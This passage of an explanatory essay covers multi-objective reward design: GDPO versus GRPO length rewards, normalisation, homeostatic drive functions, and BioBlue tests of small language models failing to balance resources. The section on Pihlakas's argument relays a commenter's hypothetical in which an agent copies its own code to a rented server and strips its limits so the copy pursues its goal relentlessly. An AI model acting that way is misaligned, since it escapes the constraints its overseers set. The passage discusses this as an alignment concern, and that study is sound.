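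| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both objectives for all three models, but both methods left every model less accurate on these problems than before training. On easier problem sets the differences were smaller, and GRPO was slightly more accurate in four of the comparisons, so the claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms" it is too strong.

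### Easy rewards and conditional ones

Accuracy fell because keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right. With both methods, the smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight on the length reward for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 had little effect, but at 0.25 the model clearly wrote more long answers to the AIME problems.

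Suppose a model earns 1 point for solving a hard problem, plus a bonus equal to the weight on length if it stays within the length limit. It solves the problem half the time if it reasons at length, and a tenth of the time if it stays within the limit. A long attempt then earns 0.5 on average, and a short attempt earns 0.1 plus the weight. Short attempts earn more as long as the weight is above 0.4, so they still earn more after the weight is lowered from 1 to 0.5. As with other step functions, the weight determines whether training favors the objective at all.

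Liu and colleagues' solution is to pay the length reward only if the answer is correct:

length reward = 1, if the answer is correct and within 4,000 tokens, and 0 otherwise

This means an attempt earns the length reward only if its answer is correct. In the example, with equal weights, a short attempt now earns 0.2 on average and a long one still earns 0.5. Trained with GDPO and the conditional reward, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 57.7% of the AIME problems, more than before training, and 12.3% of its answers were too long. Trained with GRPO and the same reward, it solved 53.3%, and 29.2% of its answers were too long. Changing the weight on length now also had a steady, predictable effect.

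The conditional reward still lets the model give up accuracy for brevity. With equal weights, a correct short answer earns 2 points and a correct long one earns 1, so short attempts earn more on average if they succeed more than half as often as long ones. The reward also still changes abruptly at the 4,000-token limit. A correct answer of 3,999 tokens earns as much as one of 400, and a correct answer of 4,001 tokens earns as much as one of 30,000. GRPO's longest answers grew sharply late in training, even though nearly all its answers met the limit.

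Other developers soon adopted separate normalisation. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains models to turn music into programs, uses GDPO because high-variance rewards can dominate a sum. *APE* (2026) uses it to train models that improve prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for models that search for information. These projects show the method is practical in several fields, but adopting it does not independently test whether it beats a well-scaled sum.

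### What normalising overrides

Normalising each reward makes the exchange rate between objectives depend on the answers the model happens to write. In the translation example, the designer's scoring made a point of readability worth a point of accuracy. If that was deliberate, translation D was the best, and normalising made the update worse. If the designer simply added two convenient scores, scaling each by its spread within the group is at least more sensible than relying on arbitrary units. A designer who wants one objective to count more than another has to apply the weights after normalising, as GDPO does, because normalising cancels any factor applied earlier.

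Normalising can also amplify trivial differences. If four answers have accuracy scores between 0.700 and 0.703, the differences between them count as much as differences between scores ranging from 0 to 1 would in another group. These small differences may only be noise in the grader.

The same process weakens large penalties. Suppose 15 of 16 answers are equally safe and one contains a violation. After normalisation, that answer's safety advantage is −3.75, whether the violation lowered its score by a thousandth of a point or by a million points. A designer therefore can't rely on an unbounded penalty to deter severe violations. Severity still matters when a group contains both a minor and a severe violation, because the severe one gets the lower advantage.

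## Keeping several quantities in range

An agent that runs for weeks has to maintain what it has gained. Suppose the greenhouse has a tank of water and a store of food that carry over from day to day and slowly run down. The designer wants 60 units of each. With less water the plants wilt, and with more their roots rot. With less food people go hungry, and with more the food spoils. Both objectives are therefore homeostatic.

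The usual approach is to give each quantity a target, penalise deviation in either direction, and have the agent work on the most pressing need. This requires a definition of "most pressing". A tank that is 30 units short may matter more than a store that is 10 units short, or it may be better to close the smaller gap first because that takes less work.

### How the drive function ranks two needs

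Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a definition in their model of how animals learn. They combine all of an animal's needs into one number, the drive:

D = (|gap₁|^n + |gap₂|^n + …)^(1/m)

Each gap is the distance between a level and its target. The reward for an action is the drive before it minus the drive after it. The same meal therefore earns a positive reward when the animal is hungry and a negative one when it is full.

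The exponent n determines which need the agent meets first. A small reduction in gap₁ lowers the drive (gap₁/gap₂)^(n − 1) times as much as an equal reduction in gap₂. The table applies this to a greenhouse that is 30 units short of water and 10 short of food. An hour of pumping still adds 10 units of water, an hour of planting still adds 6 units of food, and the agent always chooses the job that lowers the drive fastest.

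| Exponent n | Value of a unit of water, in units of food | First job | The agent changes jobs when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Planting | Food reaches its target |
| 1 | 1 | Pumping | Water reaches its target |
| 2 | 3 | Pumping | Water is 6 units short |
| 4 | 27 | Pumping | Water is 8.4 units short |

When n is 1, the size of the gaps makes no difference, and the agent does the faster job first. When n is above 1, larger gaps count for more, and as n grows, the agent comes closer to always serving the largest gap. When n is below 1, the agent prefers to close small gaps first, which could leave a serious shortage until last. The formula has no weights, so the choice of units determines how much each quantity counts.

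The exponent m affects the size of the rewards. It doesn't affect the order, because the root applies to the whole sum. With n = 4 and m = 2, reducing the food gap from 10 to 9 earns 19 points if the tank is at its target, but only 1.9 if the tank is 30 units short. Keramati and Gutkin want this effect because one need often suppresses interest in another. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

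They require n > m > 1, which also makes the agent avoid risk, as a concave desirability curve does. With n = 4, m = 2 and a single need, for example, the drive is the squared distance from the target. (They describe the case m = n = 1 as Euclidean distance, but it gives the sum of the gaps. Both exponents would have to be 2.)

Rewarding changes in the drive penalizes delay only if future rewards are discounted. Suppose the drive starts at 10. One agent brings it to 0 at once and keeps it there, while another lets it rise to 20, then lowers it to 10 and then to 0. Without discounting, both earn 10 points, because the second agent recovers everything it lost. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first still earns 10 but the second earns only 7.1. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with any discounting, the policy that earns the most reward also has the smallest discounted sum of drives. They suggest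 that this is why animals discount the future. A designer can also subtract the drive itself from the reward at every step, which penalizes delay even without discounting.

An agent that learns by trial and error might do itself serious harm before it learned that extremes are bad. In one simulation, an agent started 30 units from its target and moved one unit at a time. Over a million trials, it never strayed more than 40 units from the target. Among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units. A long run of steps in the wrong direction is unlikely by chance, and each such step brings a punishment that makes the agent less likely to repeat it. This protection depends on the steps being small, because an agent that could flood a greenhouse by opening one valve would receive no earlier punishments to steer it away.

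The model also allows for mistaken rewards. Keramati and Gutkin assume that animals use taste to estimate how much a meal will help before digesting it. This would explain why animals seek out saccharin, which has no calories. In an experiment they simulate, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that gave them water by mouth, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach.

Other researchers have since used the model in *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression* and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*. It is less clear whether brains compute anything like a drive, though a designer can use the formula whether or not they do. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* raises the question of how to observe the drive function, since the neural signals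 found so far might represent the internal state instead.

### Food in one place and water in another

Always serving the greatest need works well if switching activities takes no time. In *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015) explain that an animal in this situation does best by reducing the larger of two deficits until they are equal, then alternating rapidly between the two activities. If food and water are far apart, an animal following the same rule spends much of its time walking, a problem known as dithering.

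For example, suppose an animal lacks 40 units each of water and food. It starts at the water, an hour's walk from the food, and takes in 10 units an hour at either place. A restless animal leaves as soon as the other deficit is larger, while a patient one drinks all it needs before it goes to eat. The table shows the remaining deficits and the sum of their squares, which Marshall and colleagues use as the penalty.

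| Time | Restless: water, food | Penalty | Patient: water, food | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 30, 40 | 2,500 | 20, 40 | 2,000 |
| 4 hours | 30, 20 | 1,300 | 0, 40 | 1,600 |
| 6 hours | 20, 20 | 800 | 0, 30 | 900 |
| 9 hours | 10, 10 | 200 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The patient animal finishes in nine hours after one walk, while the restless one takes twelve hours and walks four times. But if a predator drives both away after four hours, the restless animal is better off. Marshall and colleagues therefore interrupt their simulated animal at random times and compare average penalties.

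In their model, the animal acts on a motivation for each need, which can differ from the deficit itself. If x₁ is the deficit in water, v₁ the motivation to drink and v₂ the motivation to eat, then

rate of change of v₁ = c₁ × rate of change of x₁ + c₂x₁ + c₃v₁ + c₄v₂

The motivation to eat follows the same equation with the two needs exchanged. The animal always serves its greater need if c₁ is 1, the other constants are 0, and each motivation starts equal to its deficit. If c₄ is negative, each motivation suppresses the other, which is called cross-inhibition. Once the motivation to drink is stronger, it keeps the motivation to eat low, so the animal stays at the water longer.

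The researchers varied the walking time and the rate of interruption, each over a tenfold range, and the best settings always included cross-inhibition. The gain was modest, since the best and worst settings they tried differed by just over 12% on average. They also assumed that deficits don't grow while the animal is busy with something else. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) drops this assumption. Its agents move around a grid with several resources. An agent that stays where one resource is plentiful fills that need while its other levels run down, so staying too long is also dangerous.

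Robots face the same choice. *Motivation dynamics for autonomous composition of navigation tasks* describes a physical robot whose changing motivations make it travel back and forth between two valuable locations. Prescott, Montes Gonzalez and colleagues modelled a foraging robot's control system on the basal ganglia, brain structures that help animals choose between actions, and varied the level of simulated dopamine.

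A simpler remedy for dithering is to keep the agent on its current job until the other need is greater by some margin. No choice of n and m makes an agent that looks only one step ahead persist in this way, because the drive depends on the levels and not on the agent's location. An agent that plans further ahead can learn to stay on a job longer, because walking to the other one delays its rewards.

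### Pihlakas's case for targets

Pihlakas, who helped develop the SFELLA curve, thinks homeostatic objectives would make AI systems safer. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, which draws on posts he wrote in 2017 and 2018, he argues that much of the worry about AI concerns agents that maximise something without limit. The standard example is an agent that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. An agent with a target of 100 paperclips has no reason to make a 101st, and will turn to its other targets if it has any. When all the quantities are close to their targets, it can stop acting.

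He distinguishes this from asking an agent not to try too hard, because a homeostatic objective gives the agent a reason to avoid excess. He also proposes penalising large deviations disproportionately, for example by squaring them, so that missing one objective badly adds a larger penalty than missing several by a little. For objectives with no natural target, such as money, he recommends diminishing returns.

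Pihlakas also claims that bounded objectives lower the stakes. If an agent loses 25 points a day to deviations, no plan can gain it more than 25 points a day. It should therefore reject any plan that would lose it more than that through damage to its other objectives. A maximiser has no comparable limit. But the limit works only if the other objectives account for the damage, and it weakens over time, because 25 points a day adds up to about 91,000 points in ten years.

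A target can also motivate extreme behaviour. An agent that must keep exactly 100 paperclips in a bin can always guard the bin a little better. A commenter on the post considered a lazy version of this agent, which finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. Building a fortress around the bin would be too much work for it, but it could rent a server, copy its own code there, and delete the part that makes the copy lazy. The copy would work tirelessly to raise the chance of having the right number of paperclips from 99.99% to 99.9999%. The commenter added that giving the agent other objectives doesn't obviously help, because it could attend to those while the copy built the fortress.

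Pihlakas agreed that this could happen. He replied that homeostasis is one of several properties a safe agent needs, and that he never claimed it was sufficient. He disputed that making the copy would have no downside for the agent, since the agent would be responsible for whatever the copy did. He added that a properly built copy would also have diminishing returns on wall-building and would respect the original agent's other objectives. He also said that someone who orders 100 paperclips probably wants to take them away, so the agent doesn't need to keep 100 in the bin forever.

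The last point is a good one about how to state a task. The others mostly assume that the first agent already cares about the right things. Legal responsibility deters an agent only if its objectives include the consequences, and the commenter's worry was that the agent would have no reason to build the copy properly. If the agent's objectives included the harm a fortress would do, it would have a reason not to make the copy, but the designer would have to think of that harm in advance.

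### Tests in a small grid world

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) introduces a set of tests for these ideas. An agent moves around a walled five-by-five grid in which some tiles hold food, drink, gold or silver. In the homeostatic tests, it loses points when its food or drink level is too low or too high. Other tests add dangerous tiles, wandering predators, or food that stops growing back if the agent eats too fast.

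He tested three standard learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), each with three network designs. He trained each agent for about a million steps and repeated this 100 times. He also ran GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, but only once per test. For comparison, he included an agent that moves at random and one that follows hand-written rules. The table gives average scores when the layout changed between episodes.

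| Test | Random | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, the more the better | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
| Food in range | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Food and drink in range | −181.8 | −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| Food and drink in range, plus gold | −177.3 | −174.8 | −169.1 | 16.7 |
| Food and drink in range, plus gold and silver | −176.5 | −173.5 | −167.6 | 16.8 |
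| Two agents sharing one food tile | −87.5 | −81.8 | 11.4 | 41.5 |

The best learning agents collected food almost perfectly when more was always better, but did about as well as an agent moving at random when they had to keep the amount in range. Keeping the layout fixed helped only a little, raising the best score to −72.9 for food alone and to −169.6 for food and drink.

The hand-written rules show that the tests are solvable, but the scores don't show how the other agents failed, because overeating and starving both lose points. GPT-4o mini scored −92.75 with food alone and exactly twice that with food and drink, which suggests that it failed at both needs in the same way rather than maximising one at the expense of the other. Averages can also hide rare but severe failures. In some experiments with DQN, Pihlakas saw agents do notably well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other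 5%.

The sustainability test shows how a score can reward the wrong thing by accident. The random agent scored 9.0, the highest, because it took so long to find the food that the food had time to spread across the map. The best trained agent scored 4.7, and the hand-written rules scored 0.6.

In the sharing test, an agent earns points when it lets the other eat. A designer can also make one agent's needs part of another's. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until its partner feeds it, and the episode ends if either agent's energy falls below −1. The agents can also learn to infer a partner's hidden energy level from its expressions.

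### BioBlue and language models that lose their balance

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) removed the map and gave language models only the numbers. At each step, the prompt contained the rules, the current levels, the latest rewards and the full history so far, and the model replied with how much to consume. They tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model on each task.

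In the simplest task, a model has to keep one level near a target. The level changes at random and falls by one unit per step on average. The model earns a point for each unit it consumes, but whenever the level is more than 10 units from the target, it loses 10 points per unit of deviation at every step. Both models mostly succeeded.

They did much worse with two such levels, although the levels were independent and the model could set its consumption of each separately. Often, a model managed both levels for a while and then drove one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini started consuming more and more of the second resource at step 31, mostly in amounts of 15, 20, 25, 30 and so on. By the end, it was consuming over 300 units at a time, and the level was 10,978 units above its target of 100. An action that earned about 300 points for consumption incurred a penalty of more than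 100,000. The first level stayed close to its target and ended only 3 units too high, so the model could evidently still regulate a level but had stopped doing so for the second.

Another task involved two totals with diminishing returns. The model could divide up to 10 units between them at each step. Its reward for each total was the increase in that total's base-1.01 logarithm, and it received a separate penalty for imbalance. The totals started at 110 and 120. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all 10 units to the first total from step 11 onwards and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. The last 10 units earned 0.9 points but would have earned 6.3 if the model had added them to the second total. By then, the imbalance penalty had reached 460 points per step.

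The fourth task was to harvest a stock that regrows faster when more of it is left. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much. GPT-4o mini let the stock grow to its maximum of 20 units but then took too little. In one run, it repeatedly harvested 2, 3 and 4 units, an average of 3, although it could have taken 5 at every step and kept the stock at 20.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider several explanations. The models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. They may default to maximising when unsure. Their training may have combined objectives in a plain weighted sum, which would favour concentrating on one. Or long repetition may gradually change the models' internal activity.

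The published runs fit the copying explanation fairly well, because many of the actions look like counting. In a run of the balancing task, GPT-4o mini started with 5 units for each total, then chose 4 and 6, 3 and 7, 2 and 8, 1 and 9, and 0 and 10, where it stayed. In another run with two target levels, it consumed 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 units of a resource that was already more than 200 units above its target. Counting down would not help a model maximise the resource. But copying doesn't explain why the models did so much better with a single level. A later abstract of *BioBlue* also favours the copying explanation but calls this an open question. Showing the model only the current levels could test this explanation, since the tasks don't require memory of earlier steps.

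It is hard to say how common these failures are, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose report selected runs and give no overall scores, though they have released the raw data. Some runs went well to the end. Performance on the balancing task improved when the models were explicitly told to balance the two totals, so they may partly have misunderstood what the researchers wanted, even though the rewards clearly favoured balance. The hint didn't remove the problem, however. GPT-4o mini had been given the hint in the run where it counted from 5 and 5 to 0 and 10.

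Both models are also small and date from 2024. Nobody seems to have published a replication on the much stronger models of 2026, so we don't know whether those models still fail to keep the quantities balanced in the same way. The experiment would take few resources to repeat, since it needs only short text prompts and a few lines of arithmetic per step.
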